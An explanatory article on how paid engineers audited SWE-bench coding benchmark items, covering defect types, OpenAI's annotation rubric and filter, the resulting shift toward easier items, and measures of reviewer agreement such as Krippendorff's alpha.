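# Paying professional engineers to audit AI benchmark items: methods, reviewer agreement and findings

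## What a benchmark item contains and how it can be unfair

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Each task, together with its instructions, reference answer and grading method, is a benchmark item. In an exam-style benchmark, an item can be as small as a question and its correct answer. Items in coding benchmarks are much larger: each contains a description of a change to make, an entire software project to make it in, and automated tests that grade the result. AI companies report coding scores when they release new models, and those scores are only as reliable as the items behind them. Some items have instructions that leave out what the grading requires, and others have tests that reject working code. Since 2024, OpenAI and other organisations have therefore hired professional software engineers to carry out item audits, in which they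 judge whether each item in a benchmark is clear, solvable and fairly graded.

### From GitHub issue to benchmark item

Most of the coding audits concern SWE-bench or benchmarks derived from it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) assembled 2,294 items from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, the site where programmers store open-source code and discuss changes to it. A GitHub issue is a post that reports a bug or requests a feature. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers review and merge if they accept it. When a merged pull request resolves an issue and adds tests, the project's history already contains a problem, a solution and a way to check the solution.

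Jimenez and colleagues turned that history into items with scripts. They collected 93,139 pull requests. Keeping only the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed a test file left 11,407, and trial runs of the code and its tests cut these to the final 2,294. Each item has four parts:

- The issue text, meaning the titles and descriptions of the issues that the pull request resolved. The average length is 195 words.
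- The repository before the fix. This is the project's whole codebase as it stood just before the change, on average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines without the tests.
- The gold patch, the human-written code change that originally solved the task and now serves as the reference solution. It edits 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files.
- The hidden tests, which come from the test files that the same pull request edited. A script separates them from the gold patch by looking for words such as "test" in the file paths.

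The model receives the issue text and the repository and must write a patch. It does not receive the gold patch or the hidden tests.

To sort the hidden tests, Jimenez and colleagues ran them twice, first on the old code and then with the gold patch in place. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are called fail-to-pass tests, and they check whether the problem is gone. Tests that passed both times are called pass-to-pass tests, and they check that the patch has not broken something else. A model gets credit for an item only if every test in both groups passes. The median item has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, so a single test written by one contributor often determines whether the problem counts as fixed.

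OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a good item from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on that same expression and compares the result with the correct answer, so any repair that fixes the bug will pass, however it is written.

### Why the material fits a test badly

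OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that these issues and pull requests were tools of collaboration, and that maintainers and contributors often discussed a change at length before agreeing on it. They were not written as exam questions, and a person reporting a bug could be vague because a maintainer would ask for details. The benchmark item keeps the opening post and the final tests but drops most of the conversation in between. SWE-bench stores some of the early comments in a separate field, but Jimenez and colleagues did not show them to the models they tested, and the field stops at the pull request's first commit, so it omits whatever the reviewers settled later.

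Unlike the issue text, the tests come from a contributor who has already written the fix. The contributor writes them to convince a reviewer that this particular change works and to stop anyone from breaking it later. For those purposes, it is reasonable for a test to call a helper function by the name the contributor gave it. But when a benchmark uses the same test to grade other solutions, the test partly measures how closely they resemble the contributor's.

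*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of a harder successor to SWE-bench, defines a sound item as one where "every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails". If the hidden tests reject some correct patches, scores come out too low. If they accept some wrong or incomplete patches, scores come out too high.

The trial runs behind SWE-bench establish much less than this. They show that the gold patch is in *T* and that the unmodified code is not, but they show nothing about any other possible patch. They also do not show that the gold patch is in *S*, since the contributor may have done more than the issue required, or something else.

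Jimenez and colleagues foresaw one of the problems. Names for new functions are arbitrary, so a test that calls a function first introduced in the gold patch may be impossible for anyone to pass. They tried to remove such items by searching the logs of the first test run for the errors that a missing name produces. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an item, pylint-4551, that passed both this filter and a later screening by engineers even though its tests import such a function.

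Prompts can also be underspecified when they don't come from scraped GitHub history. *TestJack* (2026), a paper on automated audits of coding benchmarks, counts 29 tasks with underspecified prompts among the 113 in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. It seems to be hard to write down everything that one's own tests require, even when trying to.

### Four defects and their effect on scores

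OpenAI sorts the faults it finds in coding items into four main types, and auditors elsewhere use similar lists.

An overly strict test rejects correct solutions because they differ from the reference in some unstated detail. The pylint item is a clear case. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and a user had asked for its diagram generator to make use of type hints, the notes in Python code that record what kind of value a variable holds. The fix happened to introduce a function called `get_annotation`. The issue text never mentions that name, but the test file imports it in its opening lines, so a solution that does the same job under another name fails before the tests have examined anything it does. Scores come out too low. (OpenAI earlier called these narrow tests.)

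An underspecified prompt leaves out something that the grading requires and that a solver could not reasonably infer. In another SymPy item, sympy-18199, the original pull request fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The item's text describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two, so the score is again too low. OpenAI used to call this defect "wide tests", which placed the fault in the tests rather than the prompt. Changing either one can fix the mismatch.

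A low-coverage test checks too little, so incomplete or wrong solutions pass and the score is too high. Dan and colleagues found one in a task from the project flipt, where the solver has to add a cache, a store for data that the program will need again. The tests cover only the cases in which something goes wrong. A cache would pass even if its write function did nothing and its read function always reported that it found nothing.

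A misleading prompt points the solver toward the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests. In one task from the project webclients, the instructions specify that a function takes an Element object, but the hidden test passes it a Document object. Solvers who follow the instructions most closely are the most likely to fail, so misleading prompts also lower scores.

Two other faults fall outside these four types. The instructions sometimes give away the solution, which makes the item easier than its builders intended. The grading environment is also sometimes faulty, for example because a required component is missing, and correct patches then fail for reasons unrelated to their code.

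Three of the four main types of defect lower scores, and the fourth raises them. Within a single benchmark these errors can partly cancel, so the average looks plausible even though many individual grades are wrong. The defects also affect some models more than others. A model whose training data included the gold patch may use the unstated function name and pass an item that is unfair to other models.

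The damage also grows as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 20 of which reject every honest solution. A weak model that solves 10% of the fair items scores 8, and the unfair items account for 20 of its 92 failures, or 22%. A strong model that solves 95% of the fair items scores 76, and the unfair items account for 20 of its 24 failures, or 83%. In 2023 the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench, and at that level hardly anyone would have noticed a few hundred impossible items. Dan and colleagues report a later stage, in which a growing share of the remaining failures comes from the tasks themselves.

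### A worked example: scikit-learn 14520

OpenAI's 2024 article presents one defective item in full. The item comes from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, and concerns `TfidfVectorizer`, a component that turns text documents into rows of numbers. Its `transform` method accepts an argument named `copy`, but a user noticed that the code further down always used `copy=False`, whatever value was supplied. The user posted links to the two relevant lines under the title "Copy param ignored in TfidfVectorizer" and ended by asking whether they had missed anything.

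The model gets only that and the repository. It first has to decide whether the behaviour is a bug or intended. If it is a bug, the obvious fix is to make the argument work by passing the user's value to the line that ignores it. One could also delete the argument, or correct the documentation and leave the code unchanged.

The maintainers instead deprecated the argument, so it stays in place for a while without effect, and anyone who uses it gets a warning that it will be removed. The hidden test calls a vectorizer's `transform` method with `copy=True` and passes only if the code raises a `DeprecationWarning` with a particular text. That text begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and continues with a second sentence about the end of backward compatibility in version 0.24.

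A solver who makes the argument work fails the test, because working code raises no warning. A solver who guesses that the argument should be deprecated also fails unless the warning's wording matches. Someone who knew the project well might guess the version numbers, because the scikit-learn release notes that record this change also schedule other changes for version 0.24. The wording is harder to guess. The release note for this pull request describes the deprecation in different words from the warning, so a solver who used its sentence as the warning text would have failed. According to OpenAI, the contributors arrived at the message only after some discussion in the pull request, which the model cannot see. OpenAI judged the item nearly impossible to solve.

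The item has two of the four defects. The prompt is underspecified because nothing in it calls for a deprecation, and the test is overly strict because it accepts only one phrasing of the message.

### Why an engineer has to look

This item met the criteria of every automatic check in the SWE-bench pipeline. The pull request resolved an issue and changed a test file. The test failed on the old code, which raises no warning, and passed with the gold patch. The test calls no newly invented function, so the filter for arbitrary names did not exclude the item.

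Whether a patch deserved to fail a test depends on how a competent reader would interpret the issue, so a program cannot check this as mechanically as it checks whether the patch failed. Looking for items that no model solves is not enough to find the unfair ones, because some may just be hard, and hard items are the ones a benchmark most needs to keep.

A vague issue can still be fair, because working programmers routinely fill gaps by checking neighbouring code and the project's conventions. OpenAI's later audit tried to separate ambiguity that a solver can resolve this way from requirements that nobody could have guessed. The engineers who reviewed tasks for Dan and colleagues applied a single criterion. The instructions must state any behaviour that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, but they need not reveal how the gold patch implements it.

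Applying this rule takes judgement. In a task from the project vuls, the instructions told the solver to fall back on the name of an application's directory. Two of the AI agents that tried the task did so and reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", because the gold patch strips the ending, a step the instructions did not mention. Dan and colleagues treated this as an unstated requirement and had the instructions amended, though one could argue that any careful programmer would have thought of it. The scikit-learn warning is a harder case. Users see its text, so it counts as behaviour of a sort, but instructions that quoted it in full would reduce much of the task to copying out a sentence. By 2026 AI agents were doing a good part of this reading alongside engineers, and they too have to judge what a solver could fairly have known.

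### What depends on the scores

OpenAI became interested in SWE-bench through its safety work. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In 2024, SWE-bench was one of several evaluations OpenAI used to tell whether a model had reached the Medium level of the framework's Model Autonomy risk category. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark systematically underestimated what models could do.

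The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split up that category. The part closest to coding is now AI Self-improvement, which has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold when its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model reaches the Critical threshold when it could carry out AI research entirely by itself, and OpenAI then commits to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

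A score that is too high may trigger precautions before they are necessary, but one that is too low can let a model cross one of these thresholds unnoticed, without the safeguards that should follow. Capability tests already tend to underestimate, because a model may be able to do more than a given set-up draws out of it. A passage from the framework, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound. Items that reject correct solutions lower the estimate further, by an amount that is unknown until somebody audits them.

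A single benchmark is not enough to settle such a question. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* warned that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI based the warning on internal evaluations of coding and cybersecurity and on the views of experts. On 1 September, after further evaluations, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold and would need stronger safeguards. The framework itself may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it.

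## 2024: the SWE-bench Verified campaign

OpenAI's first large audit of benchmark items began after staff considering SWE-bench as a possible measure for the Preparedness Framework realised that agents sometimes failed because a problem was badly set up. (An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line.) The OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins gave this account in a February 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults. On 5 August 2024 the best agent on the public leaderboard solved 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI did not know how many of the remaining problems were impossible to solve rather than just too hard for the models.

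OpenAI responded with an annotation campaign, in which many paid reviewers labelled items by a shared rubric. The company discarded every item that drew a serious complaint and, together with the creators of SWE-bench, published 500 of the rest on 13 August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers did not repair items, so those 500 keep their original issue texts and hidden tests.

Correct patches sometimes failed because the test environments were unreliable, a known fault that reviewers could not fix by reading the items. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team therefore built a new evaluation harness, the program that applies a patch and runs the tests. It runs each item in a Docker container, an isolated copy of the software set-up that the item needs.

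### Recruiting and training the reviewers

OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 items by hand, carefully enough to be confident of the answers. Every prospective reviewer then had to pass a test on these items. OpenAI gave candidates detailed feedback throughout, so the test also served as training. The campaign ultimately used 93 software developers, all experienced in Python.

Most of the engineers did not need prior knowledge of the twelve projects from which SWE-bench takes its items, and OpenAI gave them time to get to know each codebase they worked on. Outsiders are better placed to notice a cryptic bug report, which a long-standing SymPy contributor might find clear. However, they may also mistake a test for arbitrary when it enforces a convention that the project follows everywhere.

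OpenAI randomly selected 1,699 of the 2,294 items in SWE-bench and had three developers label each one separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per developer. When the Latent Space interviewer remarked that this had tripled the cost, Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, answered that the job required it, because a reviewer has to understand the problem and the patch in the context of a whole codebase and can easily miss something. She added that "maybe we should have done more".

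### The rubric, question by question

The reviewers worked from OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, a form with nine numbered questions in three sections. Its introduction lists two assumptions behind the benchmark for them to check: that the issue is clear enough to work from and that the tests match it. Reviewers then had to open the linked pull request and familiarise themselves with it and the relevant code before going on.

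Section 1 showed the issue text. Reviewers imagined themselves as experienced engineers who had the issue and the full codebase but could not ask anyone for clarification. They then rated whether the text was clear enough for a meaningful attempt. Section 2 showed the gold patch and the tests, and reviewers rated whether all reasonable solutions would pass. Both ratings ran from 0 to 3.

| Label | Issue text | Hidden tests |
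| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires | Every possible solution would pass |
| 1 | Some blanks to fill in, but a sensible interpretation exists | Most correct solutions would pass, though perhaps not some unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, so that it is unclear what success would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

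A real item illustrates each level. The scikit-learn item about the ignored `copy` argument appears twice, with its issue text as the example of a 2 and its tests as the example of a 3. The reviewer of the `kernS` item from SymPy gave it 0 on both scales, noting that the bug is easy to reproduce from the issue and that the test covers exactly that case.

Reviewers had to give a written reason of at least 100 characters, about one sentence, for each of their two ratings. OpenAI asked them to cite file names, functions or lines of code when explaining the clarity rating. Requiring reasons slows careless clicking and lets anyone who later doubts a label check the reviewer's explanation. OpenAI published the annotations along with the benchmark.

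In Section 3, reviewers first estimated how long an experienced engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase would need to understand the problem and write a solution. They chose from four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. If the issue was hopelessly vague, they were to assume that somebody had clarified what the solution should do, but not how. The estimate therefore measures the work separately from the quality of the description.

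Reviewers then answer a yes-or-no question about "other issues", meaning any further reason not to use the item, with space for notes. Finally, they rate their overall confidence in these answers from 1 to 5. The filtering rule did not use this rating, so a complaint could remove an item even when the reviewer was unsure.

### Weak points in the design

OpenAI chose a four-level scale over yes or no to capture more detail, but the filter used only the boundary between 1 and 2, removing items rated 2 or higher. For the tests, a 1 means they reject "unusual" solutions, and a 2 means they reject "perfectly reasonable" ones. Two competent engineers can agree on which solutions a test would reject and still disagree about whether those solutions are unusual or perfectly reasonable.

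Because of the order of the questions, reviewers had already looked at the finished solution when they rated the issue text. Knowing the answer can make a vague sentence look clear, so some issues probably got a better clarity rating than a fresh reader would have given them. To prevent some leaks, OpenAI told reviewers not to follow external links or read the discussion below the issue. But a pull request on GitHub has its own discussion, and in the scikit-learn case the contributors settled the wording of the warning there.

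Reviewers had to see the solution at some stage, because they couldn't spot a missing requirement without knowing what it was. A form could have captured their view of the issue both without and with the solution by asking them to read the issue and write down what they would build before opening the pull request.

The question about tests, headed "False Negatives", has a larger gap because it covers only whether a correct solution might fail. A test so weak that almost any patch would pass it should get a 0 on this scale, since every reasonable solution would pass. For example, the one line added to the `kernS` item's test checks a single expression, so a patch that fixed that expression but left similar ones broken would get full credit. The reviewer's 0 was still correct under the form's question. The word "broad" at level 3 does not fill the gap either. It most likely refers to tests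 that check behaviour outside the issue, since the form's introduction warns against tests of unrelated functionality.

Reviewers could therefore report low-coverage tests only under "other issues". OpenAI's article gives easily gamed tests as an example of what that question was for, but the form doesn't include this example, so reviewers had to think of the problem themselves.

The form has no question about issue texts that give away the answer either. Some researchers think suggested fixes leak the answer and make the benchmark too easy. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, disagree, because real bug reports often propose a fix and many projects ask for one in their issue templates. Either way, the rubric mainly catches items that are too harsh on the solver and does little to catch items that are too lenient. That fits OpenAI's worry at the time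 that the benchmark underestimated its models. But the cleaned benchmark could therefore overestimate them, and nobody had measured by how much.

Later users have treated the labels as covering more than the reviewers assessed. On the test question, OpenAI's reviewers judged only whether correct solutions would pass. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a study of automated item review led from Zhejiang University, uses their answers as labels for "test coverage", which it defines to include whether wrong solutions can pass.

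The same researchers checked how well reviewers had followed the rubric. They examined items that all three reviewers had rated on the same side of the cutoff, looking for issues wrongly rated clear when key information was behind a link, and tests wrongly rated fair when they required an error message that the issue never mentioned. They removed 34 items from their clarity set and 148 from their test set, including some on which the researchers themselves could not agree.

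Both of their printed examples of mistakes are arguable, though, so the count of 148 may be too high. In one, from the plotting library matplotlib, the missing information is in an embedded screenshot, and OpenAI had told reviewers during the campaign to assume that such images would be visible. In the other, from the web framework Django, the supposedly arbitrary message is the stock wording of argparse, the standard Python library that the code builds on, so a correct fix would probably print it anyway. Some real mistakes certainly got through, including pylint-4551 with its unstated function name, although reviewers had instructions on the form to look carefully for exactly that problem.

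The engineers had to find such faults by reading. The form did not require them to attempt the task or run the tests, and the only solution they were shown was the gold patch, which passes the tests by construction. Watkins told Latent Space that a faulty item is much easier to recognise when you can compare it with a strong agent's best attempt. In 2024, agents were too weak to produce many attempts worth studying.

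### From 1,699 items to 500

OpenAI kept the most severe of the three labels for each question. An item whose tests were labelled 0, 0 and 2 therefore counted as a 2 and was removed. OpenAI also removed any item with a major problem under "other issues". It reasoned that problems are easy to overlook, so one reviewer who saw a problem should outweigh two who did not. It accepted that the rule would also remove good items.

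The results were worse than most users of the benchmark would have guessed:

- Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for an underspecified issue.
- They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.
- Taking these together with the "other issues", the rule removed 68.3% of the items.

The last figure is the share of items to which at least one of the three reviewers seriously objected, not the share that is broken. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous". How many sound items it removed depends on how often a lone objector was wrong, and the three reviewers of an item frequently disagreed.

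Most of the removed items had complaints about their tests. Only 7.2% of the items (68.3 minus 61.1) were removed without one. At least 22.8% (61.1 minus 38.3) had an issue text that all three reviewers accepted but tests that at least one of them did not. This could be because reviewers didn't notice that a detail was missing from the issue until they examined the tests, or because many clear bug reports had fixes that came with narrow tests. The totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

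About 539 items remained. OpenAI took all 45 that reviewers had estimated would take over an hour to solve, and filled the other places at random from the easier ones. It presented the result as a replacement for both the full SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection that many developers were using.

### Harder items were more likely to go

OpenAI favoured hard items when it drew the final set, but the benchmark still became easier. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), a related benchmark of tasks that involve images, lists the share of items in each difficulty band before and after the campaign. The last column below is an estimate based on those shares and the number of items that passed the audit, adjusted for the random draw among the easier items.

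| Estimated time | 1,699 items reviewed | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Share that survived the filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 37.7% | 38.8% | about 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 56.3% | 52.2% | about 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 6.1% | 8.4% | about 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | about 6% |

Items estimated to take more than an hour to solve fell from 22.2% of the benchmark to 9.0%. Items in the quickest band were roughly eight times as likely to be kept as those in the slowest band, which now has only three items.

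The rule contains nothing about difficulty, so this must come from the reviewers' complaints. A larger change gives a contributor more occasions to invent a name or add behaviour that the issue does not mention, and the tests may then check for it. The labels studied in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* fit this explanation. The gold patch averaged 78 lines in the SWE-bench items whose tests all three reviewers had faulted, and 14 lines in those whose tests all three had accepted. Under this rule one fault was also enough to exclude an item, and a long task gives three reviewers more material in which to find one.

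### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

OpenAI tested the new benchmark with GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A language model cannot edit a codebase on its own, so developers run it inside a scaffold, software that supplies prompts and tools and turns the model's output into a patch. According to OpenAI, the older model GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite depending on the scaffold. With Agentless, the best open-source scaffold, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench.

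The model was the same, so the rise in its score must have come from the changes to the benchmark. The campaign had either removed items that nobody could fairly solve or made the test easier by removing hard ones.

OpenAI compared scores within each difficulty band, averaged over several scaffolds, to test whether scores had risen because the new benchmark had more easy items or because it had removed impossible ones. If it only had more easy items, a model's overall score should rise, but its score within a band, such as items taking 15 minutes to an hour, should not. SWE-bench Lite roughly fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, scores also rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which contain most of the items. OpenAI called this consistent with having removed impossible items at every level of difficulty.

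The change in the mix of difficulty bands cannot by itself explain GPT-4o's rise from 16% to 33.2%. If its success rate in each band had stayed fixed, each band's contribution to the score would have changed in proportion to its share. The under-15-minute band's published share grew the most, from 24.5% to 38.8%, a factor of 1.58. Even if all of GPT-4o's successes had been in that band, the new mix would have raised its score to only about 25%.

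The bands are wide, and the second one groups a 16-minute fix with a 59-minute one. If the filter tended to remove the longer tasks within a band, as it did across the bands, some of the rise within each band also came from a shift to easier items. Clear writing may also blur the comparison. Annotators for *SWE-bench Multimodal*, who used the same four bands, rated tasks with fuller descriptions as quicker. OpenAI's argument shows that the change of mix does not explain the whole rise, but it does not show how much of the remainder came from removing unfair items.

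GPT-4o also solved about 8% of the items that the filter discarded. It scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the 31.7% of items that survived, so the surviving items account for about 10.5 of the 16 percentage points and the discarded items for the other 5.5. Some of the successes on discarded items may reflect weak tests or solutions that the model had seen in training, but many were probably on fair items that a single reviewer had vetoed.

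The time estimates came from people who did not do the tasks. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had engineers attempt six of the items for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours, as predicted. Four tasks in the under-15-minute band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, according to Brand and Denain. They point out that six tasks are too few for strong conclusions and that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew the projects. OpenAI's estimates were for an engineer who had already spent a few hours preparing, so a newcomer would be slower.

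The order of the difficulty bands has proved more reliable than the time estimates themselves. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, GPT-5 solved 84% of the items in the quickest band, 65% in the next and 26% in the one-to-four-hour band.

Newer models have scored far higher than GPT-4o's 33.2%. By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark because models had seen some of its items in training and faulty tests had survived the campaign. On 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the Vals AI leaderboard with 97.0%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it.

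### Clear problems and ordinary engineering work

An item that passes all three reviewers has a well-written description and a solution on which reasonable people would agree, but much professional work has neither. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, call the remaining items a "somewhat biased subset of real-world coding". Engineers often receive vague requests and are trusted to work out the details. The campaign removed such issues even when a person with more context could have handled them.

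They describe the remaining items as mostly small repairs, and cite an Amazon analysis in which 87% are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. The reviewers estimated that about 90% of the items would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. The gold patches average 5 changed lines in the quickest time band, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour band. Nearly half of the items come from Django, and five projects supply more than 80%.

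The campaign caused only part of this. SWE-bench covered just twelve projects from the start, and its scripts accepted only merged pull requests that changed a test file, which favoured small, self-contained bugs. Before any review, 77.8% of the items were tasks of under an hour. The campaign then removed most of the longer tasks and nearly all the vague ones.

OpenAI probably had to drop the vague issues, because the hidden tests check for the behaviour the original contributor chose. If an issue permits three sensible designs and the tests accept one, a pass depends partly on luck, and the score is a poor measure of how well a model handles ambiguity. Measuring that takes graders who can recognise several good answers, but they cost more than automated tests and bring back the disagreements those tests were meant to avoid. Watkins told Latent Space in 2026 that she would like future coding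 evaluations to include open-ended design decisions, where the problem is a little underspecified and the model has to choose sensibly.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified shows that a model can fix small, clearly described faults in well-known Python projects. OpenAI originally intended the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, but acknowledged that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of what the company meant by Medium risk in model autonomy and had to be used alongside other evaluations.

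### Later uses of the rubric

Other benchmark builders reused OpenAI's questions, but not always its rule that any one of three reviewers could remove an item. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven programming languages other than Python, 68 outsourced annotators reviewed 2,456 items under OpenAI's guidelines. Two people labelled each item, then reviewed each other's work until they agreed on one label. The builders kept 1,632 items, or 66%, about twice the share that survived OpenAI's filter. The comparison is loose because the items were different, but a process that lets reviewers persuade each other to drop objections can be expected to keep more items than OpenAI's rule.

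*SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of coding tasks, replaced the human reviewers with three AI models from different developers. It adapted the questions about issue clarity into a prompt and kept the veto, so a task was retained only if all three models rated its description adequate.

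## 2025: how far the engineers agreed

A rule for combining reviewers' labels, such as OpenAI's veto or discussion until consensus, affects only items on which the reviewers disagree. OpenAI published each engineer's labels separately, and in 2025 a team of software engineering researchers used them to measure the disagreement. The engineers agreed more often than they would have by chance, but much less than researchers usually require before relying on a set of labels.

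### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two reviewers give the same label. It can be high by chance. Two reviewers who each clear a random 90% of the items without reading them will agree on about 82%.

Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff devised, corrects for this. It compares how often the reviewers disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by chance:

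alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Suppose two reviewers label 100 items. Both flag the same 10 as defective, both clear the same 60, and they disagree on the other 30. Raw agreement is 70%, and observed disagreement is 0.30.

The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ. The 10 items that both reviewers flagged contribute 20 flags, and the 30 split items contribute one each, which makes 50 flags and 150 clearances. The expected disagreement is therefore 2 × (50/200) × (150/199), or about 0.377, and alpha is 1 − 0.300/0.377, or about 0.20. This means the reviewers disagreed only about a fifth less often than they would have if the same labels had been assigned at random.

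An alpha of 1 means the reviewers never disagreed, 0 means they agreed no more than they would by chance, and a negative value means they disagreed more than random labels would. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, labels with an alpha below about 0.67 are too unreliable to use as they stand, and 0.80 or more indicates solid agreement.

### Why rare defects lower the figure

Alpha depends on how often the reviewers disagree and on how common flags are. In each row below, two reviewers disagree on 30 of 100 items, so raw agreement is always 70%.

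| Both flag | Both clear | Split | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 35 | 30 | 0.503 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 0.377 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 69 | 30 | 0.270 | −0.11 |

When reviewers mark most items as fine, two labels picked at random usually match, so agreeing that an item is fine adds little to a chance-corrected agreement score. The same 30 disagreements then lower the score more than they would if the labels were more evenly split.

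This makes it hard to compare alphas between benchmarks with different shares of bad items, since equally skilled reviewers will get a lower figure on the cleaner benchmark. But the low figure also reflects real disagreement. In the last row, the two reviewers flagged 31 items between them, but both flagged only one of those items. That is a poor result if the purpose of an audit is to find defective items, however many sound items both reviewers cleared.

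### The engineers' labels re-analysed

In *SPICE*, Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues (2025) calculated alpha from OpenAI's public labels. Most of them worked at Huawei Canada, and they were building a tool to label benchmark items automatically. They reduced the four-point scales to two categories, 0–1 and 2–3, because OpenAI's filter used the same cutoff.

Alpha was 0.41 for the tests. For the clarity of the issue text, *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.24 in its introduction and 0.21 in a later section, without explaining the difference. The latest version still contains both values. All three figures are far below 0.67.

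The labels behind these statistics can be partly reconstructed from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, which kept only the items on which all three engineers agreed. Its counts, including the items the study later removed, match the percentages OpenAI published to within about one item.

| | Issue text | Tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three engineers flagged the item | 61 (4%) | 321 (19%) |
| The engineers split | 589 (35%) | 718 (42%) |
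| All three cleared the item | 1,049 (62%) | 660 (39%) |
| Raw agreement between two engineers | 77% | 72% |
| Alpha | 0.21 or 0.24 | 0.41 |

Two engineers agreed more often about the issue text than about the tests, yet alpha for the issue text is only a little over half as high because engineers seldom faulted the issue text. Based on the alphas, when one engineer called an issue too vague, a second agreed only an estimated 35% to 38% of the time. For complaints about the tests, the estimate is about 64%.

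Oliva and colleagues chose alpha partly because they believed it handles such imbalances better than Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for two reviewers. The two statistics give almost the same values here. If the 30 splits in the worked case fall evenly in both directions, both are 0.20, and both are negative in the last row of the table of invented cases.

Alpha describes the reliability of single labels, and an average of three people's labels should be more reliable than one person's. Psychologists predict the improvement with the Spearman–Brown formula. If the engineers' errors are independent, averaging three labels would raise reliability from 0.41 to about 0.68 for the tests, and from 0.21 or 0.24 to between 0.44 and 0.49 for the issue text. That would just about reach the usual minimum for the tests but not for the issue text. However, OpenAI used the harshest of the three labels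 instead of averaging them.

### Seven researchers repeat the exercise

Oliva and colleagues also applied the rubric themselves to SWE-Gym, a collection of unreviewed items of the same kind from other Python projects. They wanted to know whether an independent team could repeat OpenAI's campaign, and whether the defects OpenAI had found were limited to its twelve projects.

The team consisted of seven software engineering researchers, four of whom co-wrote the paper. All seven had at least three years of professional development experience, and the other three held doctorates in the field. They spent the first week studying OpenAI's published labels and explanations, meeting every day to settle disputes and refine their guidelines. They also had AI-written introductions to each project's structure and tests.

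Over the next seven weeks they labelled 840 items, with two people labelling each one. A label usually took 20 to 40 minutes, and starting on an unfamiliar project often added up to two hours. The work took about 882 hours, or just over an hour per item. The researchers met at least once a week to discuss conflicts and calculated alpha every week.

Alpha never reached 0.67. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for the issue text and from −0.012 to 0.39 for the tests. In the worst week, the researchers agreed about the tests no more than they would have by chance.

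Agreement about tests was comparatively high in the first week, when many items came from pydantic, a data-checking library that the team had discussed in depth during its preparation. It was lowest in the fourth week, when the team worked on SQLGlot, which translates between dialects of the database language SQL. Oliva and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that the team lacked the specialised knowledge needed to judge SQLGlot's tests. They conclude that large campaigns are impractical without developers who actively contribute to each project.

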